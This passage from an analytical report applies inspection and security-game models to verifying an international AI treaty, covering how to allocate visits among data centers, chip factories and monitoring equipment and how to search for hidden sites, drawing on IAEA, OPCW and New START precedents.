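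The agency also uses surprise. Its standard agreement allows some routine inspections without notice, and inspectors visit certain facilities on random dates with little or no notice. Under the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that most states have accepted, inspectors can visit many other locations with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Chemical weapons inspectors must give at least 120 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 or other production site. They will therefore probably miss any violation there that a state can hide in five days, however well the OPCW chooses its sites.

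Nuclear agreements also cap inspections. A reactor can receive at most one sixth of a person-year of routine inspection annually, on average. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the limit generally rises with the square root of the amount of material, so a plant with four times as much material has twice the limit. This favors the largest operators, as the square root does in the chemical lottery.

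When the IAEA extended its state-level planning in the early 2010s, Russia and several other governments objected that judgments about individual states could be subjective or discriminatory. The agency assured them that it would rely on objective factors. A security game would raise a stronger version of the same objection, because the inspector must write down how much each government would gain by cheating.

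Nuclear inspections are an imperfect model for an agreement on AI because the IAEA has its most extensive experience in countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognized nuclear-weapon states, accept IAEA inspections only at civilian facilities they have offered, and the agency selects few of these.

### New START's quotas

New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Up to ten inspections could take place at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed equipment. Both sides stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

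The inspecting side chose the base and named it only after its team had arrived in the country. The host then had to stop moving the relevant weapons at that base until the inspection began. This gave the inspector most of the benefit of random selection, as long as its choices had no pattern. Neither side announced odds, so the arrangement was closer to the simultaneous game than to a Stackelberg game led by the inspector.

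The weakness was that the number of visits was fixed. Once a host had received all ten visits to its main bases, it knew those bases were safe from further visits for the rest of the treaty year. An inspector can reduce this problem by sometimes holding visits back, as in Dresher's game. But if the host knows that a visit is being held until the end of the year, that visit doesn't deter anything the host can start and finish before then. Before the pandemic, the two sides treated the quota as an allowance to use up, and made 328 inspections in about nine years, nearly as many as the quotas allowed.

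Equal quotas were politically attractive because neither government had to admit that it needed more watching. They also worked tolerably well for two countries with arsenals of similar size. The same rule would cover countries with very different numbers of data centers much less evenly.

### The case for the constraints

Some of the OPCW's departures from the best odds make sense because the relevance score depends on what states declare about their own factories. If the owner of the pesticide plant with a score of 147 concealed its phosphorus chemistry, the score would fall to 21. If inspectors visited only high-scoring sites, cheaters could avoid them by making false declarations. Visits to Pools B and C discourage this, and the OPCW defended the split among the pools as "a balance between targeting and the deterrence factor of inspections". Declared chip counts at data centers would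 have the same weakness.

Spreading visits across countries also has benefits that the standard model leaves out. Under the guidelines that Gulay and Forman describe, at least half of the states with inspectable sites, and preferably 60 percent, should receive an industry inspection each year, and no state should wait more than about eight years. The 2022 plan reached 53 percent. Regular visits keep national officials in practice and make it harder for any government to claim that the inspectors have singled it out. A public formula also protects the inspectorate from pressure, because its staff can show that a computer drew the site.

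The caps are harder to defend on technical grounds, but negotiators had good reasons to want them. Inspections interrupt production and can expose trade secrets, and a government can more easily sign a treaty if it can tell its companies the most inspection they will face. Deterrence at 2 percent coverage may be better than no treaty. This argument is strongest for the chemical industry, where thousands of ordinary factories are subject to inspection and few are plausible places to make weapons.

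The case for a cap like the OPCW's is much weaker for AI, where a few countries would have most of the important sites. Under the OPCW's cap, a country with 300 data centers would receive at most 18 visits a year. If deterrence required a 10 percent chance of inspection at each site every year, the inspectorate would need 30. Negotiators who had to offer a limit could instead cap the average number of visits over several years and let a lottery vary the number in any one year. Companies would still know roughly how many visits to expect, but a government could never be sure that it had received its last inspection of the year.

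## How should visits be divided among data centers, chip factories and monitoring equipment?

An AI inspectorate would have a few very large sites, many small ones, and equipment that keeps working between visits. The main proposals describe in some detail what inspectors should check, but not how often. The published research on security games for AI doesn't cover this either, because Kim and colleagues apply the model to training data, evaluation and deployment rather than to treaties. The allocations below therefore use invented gains and penalties.

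### What inspectors would check

At a data center, inspectors' basic task is to count and identify the chips. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, plus serial numbers where available, and states would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, so inspectors could work out what a site should contain on any given day.

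*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a visit might go. Before the visit, the company submits its inventory, a map of the server racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records, take photographs and report any discrepancies. The paper is about US export controls, but a treaty inspectorate could use much the same steps.

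Inspectors also have to check that the hardware is real. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly replaced equipment that had already left with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend testing that equipment runs and examining the labels for tampering. A stronger but slower check is to power on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

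The sample can be small. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing or fake, a random sample of 29 will include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The sample size needed depends on the share of bad chips, so detecting 1,000 missing chips takes a sample of about 300 at a site with 100,000 chips, but only 29 at a site with 10,000.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a lottery over chips instead of sites. The inspectorate would draw serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby office for examination. No inspector would have to travel, and data centers already replace faulty chips routinely. The lottery should work well against smuggling to another country, but it would be weaker under a treaty, because a state that had moved chips to a secret site on its own territory could probably get them to the office in time.

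Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centers keep a registry of their workloads. Inspectors would rerun parts of some workloads in a data center that both sides trust and check that the results match. If the verified workloads account for nearly all of a site's chip-hours, too few remain for a prohibited training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the largest data centers regularly report their usage. Inspectors would check the chips for tampering and compare their findings with the reports.

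Those records would have to be almost complete. The draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps). It estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to perform that many, which is about 280,000 chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so a violation would be possible if even 1.3 percent of them were unexplained. At the same efficiency, the whole site could finish a prohibited run in about 28 hours. A monthly inspector would almost never see it happen, so inspections have to rely on evidence that remains after the run ends.

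Monitoring equipment could supply that evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical options: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler measure of dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allowing only slow connections between groups. The chips could still answer users' text queries but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could verify this by checking cables and cameras, without seeing any secret code.

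Much of the more advanced monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips that securely count their own operations, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An agreement that took effect sooner would have to depend more on people, cameras and paperwork.

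At a chip factory, inspectors would check that reported output matches actual output. Scher and Thiergart list inventory audits, cameras, employee interviews, and checks of the plant's reported capacity. The draft agreement would require tracking each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until it is installed in a declared data center, and would halt production at any factory where tracking was not feasible. The same production lines can make smartphone chips, but AI chips are currently easy to distinguish from these because they come with large amounts of fast memory.

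Scher and Thiergart put the number of factories that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Most AI chips come from one family of processes at TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and the draft agreement estimates that only two or three plants support it. China also has an emerging AI chip supply chain.

Data centers are far more numerous than chip factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates from 2023 of 335 to 1,325 data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. These figures include data centers that do no AI work, but the count of larger ones probably misses some in China. The paper also cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide.

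### An allocation for 215 sites

Suppose one state has 10 large data centers, 5 chip factories and 200 small data centers. An undetected violation is worth 10 to the state at a large data center, 8 at a factory and 2 at a small data center. The penalty for a detected violation is 20 everywhere, and a visit always finds a violation. These numbers are all invented. The table shows the odds of a visit needed to deter violations at each type of site, based on the threshold from earlier, and then the best odds for an inspectorate that can make only ten visits per period.

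| Type of site | Number | Gain | Coverage needed to deter | Visits needed to deter | Coverage with ten visits | Share of the ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data center | 10 | 10 | 33.3% | 3.3 | 28.8% | 2.9 |
| Chip factory | 5 | 8 | 28.6% | 1.4 | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| Small data center | 200 | 2 | 9.1% | 18.2 | 3.0% | 5.9 |
| Total | 215 | | | 22.9 | | 10 |

The small data centers need 79 percent of the visits, even though a violation at one is worth only a fifth as much as at a large one. Each needs little coverage, but there are 200 of them. If a period is one month, deterring this one state takes about 275 visits a year, more than the OPCW's 241 industry inspections worldwide before the pandemic.

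With ten visits, the state can still gain 1.35 at any site, so it violates. About the first 3.7 visits, all to large data centers and factories, lower the state's best gain from 10 to 2. Small data centers then become equally attractive, and the inspectorate must spread its visits across all 215 sites, so the remaining 6.3 visits lower the gain only from 2 to 1.35. To make the state comply, the inspectorate would need 13 more visits per period, or the parties would have to raise the penalty from 20 to about 50.

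Stationing two inspectors permanently at each large data center and factory would take 30 people and replace only 4.8 of the 22.9 visits. The small data centers would still need 18.2. There are still good reasons to station inspectors at the large sites, since a large site can break the rules in a little over a day. The draft agreement calls for continuous verification at every declared cluster, at first by inspectors with ongoing access to the chips, and notes that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

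### How small a site should states have to declare?

The total number of visits depends heavily on the minimum size for listing a site. With only the large data centers and factories, deterrence takes 4.8 visits. Adding the 200 small data centers raises this to 22.9, and adding 2,000 even smaller ones, where a violation is worth 0.2, raises it to 42.7. Each further group with ten times as many sites, each worth a tenth as much, adds about the same number of visits.

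A higher threshold saves visits but doesn't make violations at the unlisted sites less attractive, so it is safe only if those sites are too small to matter. The draft agreement sets its threshold at 16 H100s partly because a prohibited training run would take two years on that many chips.

If an agreement limits the size of a training run, any site that can exceed the limit in a reasonable time may offer most of the gain from cheating, so the gain may not shrink smoothly with the size of the site. The table uses the draft agreement's estimate of computing speed to find the smallest site that could exceed various limits in about four months. The site counts and the numbers of proposals come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who found four proposals that set a limit.

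| Limit on a training run | Proposals with this limit | Smallest site that could exceed it in four months | Data centers at least that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1 | 100 H100s | 10,000–30,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 | 1,000 H100s | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 0 | 10,000 H100s | 335–1,325 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 2 | 100,000 H100s | No estimate |

If every site in a table row needed the same coverage as a small data center in the example, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would require 30 to 120 visits per period worldwide, and a limit of 10²⁴ would require roughly 900 to 2,700. Most of these data centers probably have few or no AI chips, so the real totals should be lower, but the gap between the two limits would remain large. The training limit that negotiators choose therefore also determines the size of the inspectorate.

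Another option is to have fewer, larger sites. The draft agreement would let its technical body require states to move their chips into fewer sites if there were too many sites to monitor. If the state merged its 200 small data centers into 20, each worth 20 to a cheater, deterrence would take 14.8 visits instead of 22.9.

However, merging sites can backfire if the inspectorate is short of staff. With only ten visits, merging would raise the state's best gain from 1.35 to 4.7, because a single violation could use ten times as many chips. In this example, merging helps only if the inspectorate can make about 14 visits or more. An agreement that requires merging should therefore provide enough inspectors at the same time.

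### Sites, layers and routes

A chip that leaves a factory unrecorded is useless until someone installs it, powers it and runs a program on it, and each step gives inspectors another chance to notice. The allocation leaves out these later steps and treats a violation at a factory as complete. A violation route is a sequence of steps that a cheater must complete, and a monitoring layer is one independent way to check compliance, such as chip counts, cameras or workload records.

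Baker and colleagues explain how these fit together. They divide verification into four tasks:

- checking that states describe their declared computing accurately
- checking that the declared computing follows the rules
- checking that declared data centers have no undeclared uses
- checking that no undeclared data centers exist

A cheater needs to defeat the inspectors at only one of these tasks and will choose the one where detection is least likely. Unless the cheater combines small violations of several kinds, the overall chance of detection is therefore about the same as the chance at that task. The tasks compete for inspectors' time just as sites do in a security game.

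A cheater has to get past every layer that guards its chosen route, so an inspectorate that treated layers as separate targets would require a higher detection rate from each layer than necessary. If deterrence requires a 50 percent chance of detection, two independent layers that each catch 30 percent of violations are enough, since together they miss only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, adding whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence to the three technical options, and describe them as largely independent. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, all six would miss the same violation 1.6 percent of the time. If there were also a 5 percent chance that the state had found a way to defeat all six at once, the chance of missing a violation would rise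 to about 6.5 percent, roughly four times as high.

Different verification layers may share weaknesses. A state could weaken both whistleblower programs and interviews by choosing a small, loyal team to carry out a violation. A camera and a power sensor might send their data through the same cable. An inspectorate should look for such connections before it adds another layer, because a layer that fails whenever an existing one fails will not catch any additional violations.

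Many tasks performed by AI models have several parts, and Kim and colleagues leave open the related problem of how to represent a weakness spread over several parts as a single target. For a treaty, one answer is to make each route a target, provided that analysts can list the routes.

### Acquisition path analysis

The IAEA already plans its inspections around a state's possible routes to a nuclear weapon, which it lists using acquisition path analysis. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, combines this method with an inspection game.

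1. **Draw the network.** Each form of nuclear material is a point, and each process that turns one form into another is an arrow. The state can divert material from a declared facility, misuse such a facility, import material secretly or process it at a hidden site. Analysts leave out arrows that don't apply, such as misuse of an enrichment plant in a state without one. Experts grade each arrow from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the average is the arrow's weight.
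2. **List the paths.** A computer program finds every path that ends in weapons-usable material and adds up the weights along it to get its length. The gain from a path is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of this one. The easiest path is therefore worth 1, and a path twice as long is worth 0.5. The program keeps the unattractive paths too, because a state might choose one that inspectors had neglected.
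3. **Solve the game.** The state can comply or choose any path. The inspectorate chooses a combination of objectives, each with a cost and a chance of missing each step. Multiplying these chances along a path gives the chance of missing the whole violation. The program then finds a Nash equilibrium, and repeating this for different budgets identifies the cheapest combination that leads the state to comply.

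The third step uses the same logic as the deterrence threshold but also accounts for false alarms. A false alarm hurts the state, so the possibility of one makes complying worth slightly less than 0. The inspectorate then needs a somewhat higher chance of detection to make cheating the worse choice.

In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) tested the method on a hypothetical state, using a spreadsheet of its capabilities and a program that ranked the paths. They argue that a formal, automatic procedure makes the results comprehensive and non-discriminatory. Experts still have to supply the grades, so governments could object that the judgments are subjective, but they would at least know which grade to dispute.

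*A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) applies the method beyond nuclear material, to arms control and disarmament treaties in general, where a path could end in some other military capability. For AI, the network could start with chips and end with a prohibited model.

### Two routes to a prohibited AI model

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state has two ways to cheat. It could misuse declared chips by falsifying the workload records and getting past the sealed monitoring devices. Or it could obtain extra chips by understating a factory's output, then install them in a declared data center without registering them. The inspectorate has one team, which can visit either the monitoring devices or the factory in each period. Checks on workload records and chip registration continue either way.

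| Route | Step | Weight | Chance of missing it without a visit | Chance of missing it with a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse declared chips | Falsify workload records | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Misuse declared chips | Get past the monitoring devices | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Obtain extra chips | Understate factory output | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Obtain extra chips | Install unregistered chips | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

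Misusing declared chips has length 2, so it is worth 1 to the state. Obtaining extra chips has length 4, so it is worth 0.5. Let the penalty for a detected violation be 1.

If the team never visits the monitoring devices, inspectors miss the misuse of declared chips 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the time. The state's expected gain from cheating is then 0.56 × 1 − 0.44 × 1 = 0.12, so cheating is worthwhile. If the team always visits the devices, the chance of missing the violation falls to 40 percent and the expected gain falls to −0.20. The same calculation for extra chips gives 0.08 without a factory visit and −0.16 with one.

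The team therefore has to visit the devices at least 37.5 percent of the time and the factory at least 33.3 percent of the time. Together these require about 0.71 visits per period, so one visit per period is enough. Choosing between the two by coin toss works well, since the state's expected payoff is then −0.04 on either route.

The calculation is the same as for sites, but the targets are routes. Again, the most valuable target shouldn't always get most of the visits. Misusing declared chips is worth twice as much to the state, but the checks that run without a visit already do more to discourage it. If better workload checks cut the chance of missing false records from 0.8 to 0.7, the state would expect −0.02 from misuse even without visits, and the team could spend all its time at the factory.

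The weakest part of the calculation is the estimated probability of missing a violation. Listner and colleagues call estimating this probability for undeclared nuclear facilities an unsolved task, and there is little evidence about how AI monitoring equipment would perform against a government trying to defeat it.

### When to check the monitoring equipment

Inspectors at a data center can look for violations directly or check whether anyone has tampered with the equipment that should have recorded them. Baker and colleagues note that if a chip's security features can show signs of tampering but not prevent it, random inspections are needed to look for those signs. An inspectorate has to decide how many of its visits to use for tampering checks.

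Let m be the chance that a working device reports a violation, t the chance that a visit finds tampering, and c the coverage probability. The chance of detection is m if the state leaves the device alone and c × t if it disables the device, so the state will choose whichever option is less likely to be detected.

At a large data center in the 215-site example, deterrence requires a one-in-three chance of detection. If m is only 0.25, the state can commit a violation without tampering with the device and still expect to gain 2.5, so visits to check the device do not help deter it. If m is at least one third, inspectors only have to deter tampering. Suppose a visit finds tampering 90 percent of the time but would find the violation itself only 40 percent of the time. Deterring violations at all ten large data centers then takes 3.7 visits per period if inspectors check the devices and 8.3 if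 they look for the violation directly.

Checking the device is therefore better when the device works well enough to deter the state on its own and tampering is easier to find than the violation. Tampering will often be easier to find because the evidence lasts. A prohibited training run at a large site might be over in 28 hours, while a broken seal stays broken until someone replaces it. This holds only if the seals are hard to copy and inspectors arrive before the state can swap the whole device.

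The agreement would also have to punish tampering as severely as the violation it could hide. Otherwise, a state could break the seal, train the model and blame a careless technician. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation, and the same rule could cover broken seals.

### Remote checks first

Equipment that reports remotely could reduce visits much further. Avellar and Grunewald propose continuous remote location checks, occasional video inspections to confirm the results, and on-site visits only for high-risk cases or anomalies. The location checks measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. A quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, but not what it is doing. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

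Suppose remote monitoring of chip use and factory output catches 30 percent of violations at each of the 215 sites, and a follow-up visit always confirms them. That is enough to deter violations at the factories and the small data centers, but the large data centers together still need about 0.5 random visits per period. If 2 percent of sites produce a false alarm each period, the inspectorate also makes 4.3 visits to investigate them, for a total of 4.8 visits instead of 22.9.

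If the false alarm rate is 10 percent, the total rises to 22 visits and the savings almost disappear. This rate is therefore one of the most important numbers for an AI inspectorate, but Ansari reports that no published study gives it for detecting AI training from power use. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their workloads. A state could also set off false alarms on purpose at harmless sites to keep the inspectors busy.

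These savings also assume that the state can't secretly disable the equipment. If it can, inspectors have to go back to visiting the small data centers at random, this time to look for tampering. That takes about 20 visits per period if a visit to a site with disabled equipment detects the tampering 90 percent of the time. Equipment that raises an alarm when someone interferes with it would make most of those visits unnecessary. For an agreement that covers hundreds of small sites, such an alarm may be more useful than a modest improvement in the equipment's ability to recognize prohibited training.

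## What if the state cheats at many sites or at a hidden one?

A state could violate an AI agreement at several data centers in the same month, or at one unknown to inspectors. The standard model excludes both possibilities. Several violations at once mostly change how inspectors should combine their visits. A hidden site is a bigger problem because it can make many visits to declared sites pointless.

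### Several violations at once

In the three-site example, with one visit per period, the state expects to gain 0.87 from a violation at any single site. Whether a second violation helps the state depends on what inspectors learn when they find the first.

If discovering one violation exposes all of them, spreading violations across sites hurts the state. Inspectors visit either A or B 78 percent of the time, so a state that violates at both keeps its combined gain of 16 22 percent of the time and otherwise incurs the penalty of 10, for an average loss of 4.19.

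If each site's gain and penalty are separate from those at the other sites, the state expects to gain 0.87 from each violation and 2.62 from violating at all three sites. The inspector faces the same problem as when the sites belong to three separate states, and the allocation that was best in that case lowers this state's total gain to 2.25.

The deterrence threshold is less fragile than these allocations. At 1.161 visits per period, the state's expected gain from a violation at any one site is zero. Its expected gain from violations at several sites is also zero if each is caught and punished separately. If discovering one violation exposes them all, cheating at more sites makes the state worse off, as long as inspectors decide whether to visit each site independently and the violations are worth no more together than apart.

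When a state cheats at several sites, however, its chance of escaping depends on which sites the inspector visits together as well as on each site's coverage probability. Suppose an inspector visits two of four sites in each period, and each site has a coverage probability of 0.5. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose between the first two sites and the last two, a state that violates at the first two escapes half the time. If the inspector instead picks one of the six possible pairs with equal odds, coverage is the same, but the state escapes only one time in six. An inspectorate that always combines visits to neighboring sites to save money therefore makes it safer to cheat at several of them at once.

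Korzhyk and colleagues studied attackers who can hit several targets, with separate gains and losses for each. The defender's Stackelberg and Nash odds can then differ, so the defender needs to know whether the attacker sees the odds. One of their examples has three targets, one guard and two attacks.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded |
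|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | −11 | −10 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The defender suffers a very large loss if the first target is attacked, even when it is guarded. A defender who can commit guards it two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. This makes all three targets equally attractive to the attacker, who hits the second and third under the tie-breaking rule. The defender loses 5 on average.

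If the attacker can't see the odds, guarding the first target won't divert an attack, and it reduces the loss from one by only 1. The defender therefore does better by tossing a coin to decide which of the other two targets to guard. The attacker always hits the first target and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5. The first target resembles a data center where inspectors would learn of a prohibited AI model only after its training had finished. Visits to such a data center are valuable almost entirely because they deter cheating.

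Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the attacker had one attack and each guard covered one target, the Stackelberg odds were always a Nash strategy. When each guard covered two or three targets, the odds were not a Nash strategy in less than 6 percent of games, and this never happened when guards had enough different trips to choose from. With two or three attacks, it happened in many games under a wide range of settings, and adding the second attack caused the largest increase. Random payoffs don't resemble those of a treaty, so these frequencies can't predict how often a real inspectorate would have the problem. But an inspectorate that expects several violations needs to consider whether the state can see its odds.

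### Splitting a training run

For AI, the most worrying violations are those in which each site does part of the same job. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) by linking computers on different continents. Ansari compares splitting a run to stay below reporting thresholds with splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so an inspectorate may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

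In the 215-site example, the state is better off not splitting a run across small data centers. Deterrence takes a coverage of 33 percent at a large data center and 9.1 percent at a small one. If the state splits a run that would be worth 10 at a large data center among ten small ones, and the inspectorate chooses sites independently, inspectors visit at least one of the ten 61 percent of the time. Even if they recognized the violation on only half of their visits, the chance of detection would be 37 percent, still above the 33 percent needed at a large data center.

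The result reverses if the state needs only a few sites. If four small data centers could complete the same run, inspectors would visit at least one of them only 32 percent of the time, and the state would expect to gain about 0.5. Separate violations at those four sites would be worth only 8 in total, so the site-by-site calculation leaves out the extra value of combining them. Raising the coverage of small sites to 9.6 percent would correct this and take only about one more visit per period. If two sites were enough to complete the run, coverage would have to rise to 18 percent, which would double the number of visits to small sites.

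These figures assume that finding one part of the run exposes the rest. If inspectors could prove only a minor breach at the site they visited, the state would again face a separate gamble at each site, with a small penalty if caught. An agreement could prevent this by treating hosting any part of a split run as a full violation.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that splitting a training run across sites takes more hardware in total. He concludes that chip registries, whistleblower programs, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together keep such projects detectable. Another response is to require monitoring of smaller groups of chips, though Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that this makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

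### Sites that are not on the list

Suppose the state in the three-site example could also build a hidden site, where a violation is worth 5. The inspectorate has a 20 percent chance of finding it through tips, satellite images and other intelligence, and the penalty is again 10. The state expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.

If the inspectorate spends its whole visit on the declared sites, it lowers the state's expected gain there to 0.87, so the state cheats at the hidden site instead and gains 2. Lowering the expected gain at the declared sites below 2 is therefore wasted effort. Lowering it to 2 takes coverage of 0.40 at A, 0.25 at B and 0.14 at C, or 0.79 visits in total, which leaves 0.21 of a visit to search for hidden sites.

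Using all of that 0.21 on search would not help either, because the state could still gain 2 at a declared site. The inspectorate has to lower both payoffs together, as if the hidden site were a fourth site on the list. Suppose a full visit's worth of effort raises the chance of finding the hidden site by 50 percentage points, and smaller amounts raise it in proportion.

| Effort at declared sites | Effort on search | State expects at declared sites | State expects at hidden site | State's best payoff |
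|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.79 | 0.21 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Full deterrence would take 1.16 visits to declared sites, plus search effort equal to another 0.27 of a visit. If extra search achieved nothing, no number of visits to declared sites would be enough, and the parties would have to raise the penalty for a hidden site to 20. That may be easier to agree on than higher penalties in general, because a government can blame a discrepancy at a declared site on a clerical error but would struggle to explain a secret data center.

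A hidden site changes the 215-site example even more. If the state could hide a data center worth 8 and inspectors had a 20 percent chance of finding it, the state would expect to gain 2.4 there. A violation at a small declared data center is worth only 2, so visiting any of the 200 would be pointless. The inspectorate could use about 3.5 of its ten visits at the large data centers and factories, but the other 6.5 would achieve nothing until it improved its search for the hidden site. Raising the chance of finding that site from 20 to 29 percent would deter the state from using it. Deterring violations at every small data center would make sense only after that.

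Game theorists began studying this problem when nuclear inspectorates gained wider rights to look for undeclared activities. Their solution assigns each location in a state an inspection probability based on a subjective rating of its importance. Acquisition path analysis also covers hidden facilities. Both methods let analysts compare searches with routine inspections on the same scale, but neither can provide the probability that a search will succeed.

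That chance depends on how many places inspectors would have to search. With a gain of 5, a penalty of 10 and no other source of information, each building where the state could put its hidden site needs a one-in-three chance of a visit. The inspectorate therefore needs 100 visits per period if 300 buildings are suitable, but only two if satellite images or informants narrow the list to six.

### How findable are undeclared data centers?

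The research group Epoch AI catalogs the world's largest AI data centers using satellite images and permits. In the images, it looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that analysts can't rely only on permits and company announcements, so images are a useful check on them.

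These clues become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how the cooling equipment changes.

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Central chillers on 3% of all buildings |
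| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | On 43% of all buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

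One estimate is that sites of about 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying to hide them, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. The evidence is thin because the 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

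A stricter limit on training makes hidden sites harder to find, because a smaller site is enough to break it. Inspectors who go by appearance alone have a reasonable chance of finding a site large enough to exceed 10²⁶ operations in four months, but almost no chance of finding one just large enough to exceed 10²⁴.

Better algorithms have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in about seven months at the fastest. An estimate of how well a search works would soon be out of date unless the agreement also slowed research.

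A state hiding a data center is more likely to put it underground or in a disguised industrial building than on the seabed, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The paper examines whether a state could train a leading model underwater with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a problem because large training runs need them constantly. When Meta trained one of its Llama models on about 16,000 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

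Their analysis also shows that the best time to search may be before a site opens. An underwater data center would be hard to detect once it was running, but only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables it would need. Analysts can track those ships. Tracking them wouldn't reveal a site that the state had finished before monitoring began, although maintenance visits might. An inspectorate should therefore expect its chance of finding a hidden site to change over time, and not assume a fixed number such as 20 percent.

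Tracking the chips is probably more reliable than looking for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach, in part because so few companies make AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for ten hidden sites with 100,000 chips each, though nothing suggests any one owner holds them all.

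If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the inspectorate has to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. A visit to a chip factory therefore also limits what a hidden site can contain. A model that counts only the violations a visit would find at the factory will assign too few visits there.

People are another source of information that doesn't depend on what a building looks like. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple to set up but uncertain in effect.

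### Challenge inspections

Intelligence about a hidden site is of limited use if inspectors cannot visit it. A challenge inspection is a visit to any place, declared or not, where another member state suspects a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, six of which include challenge inspections.

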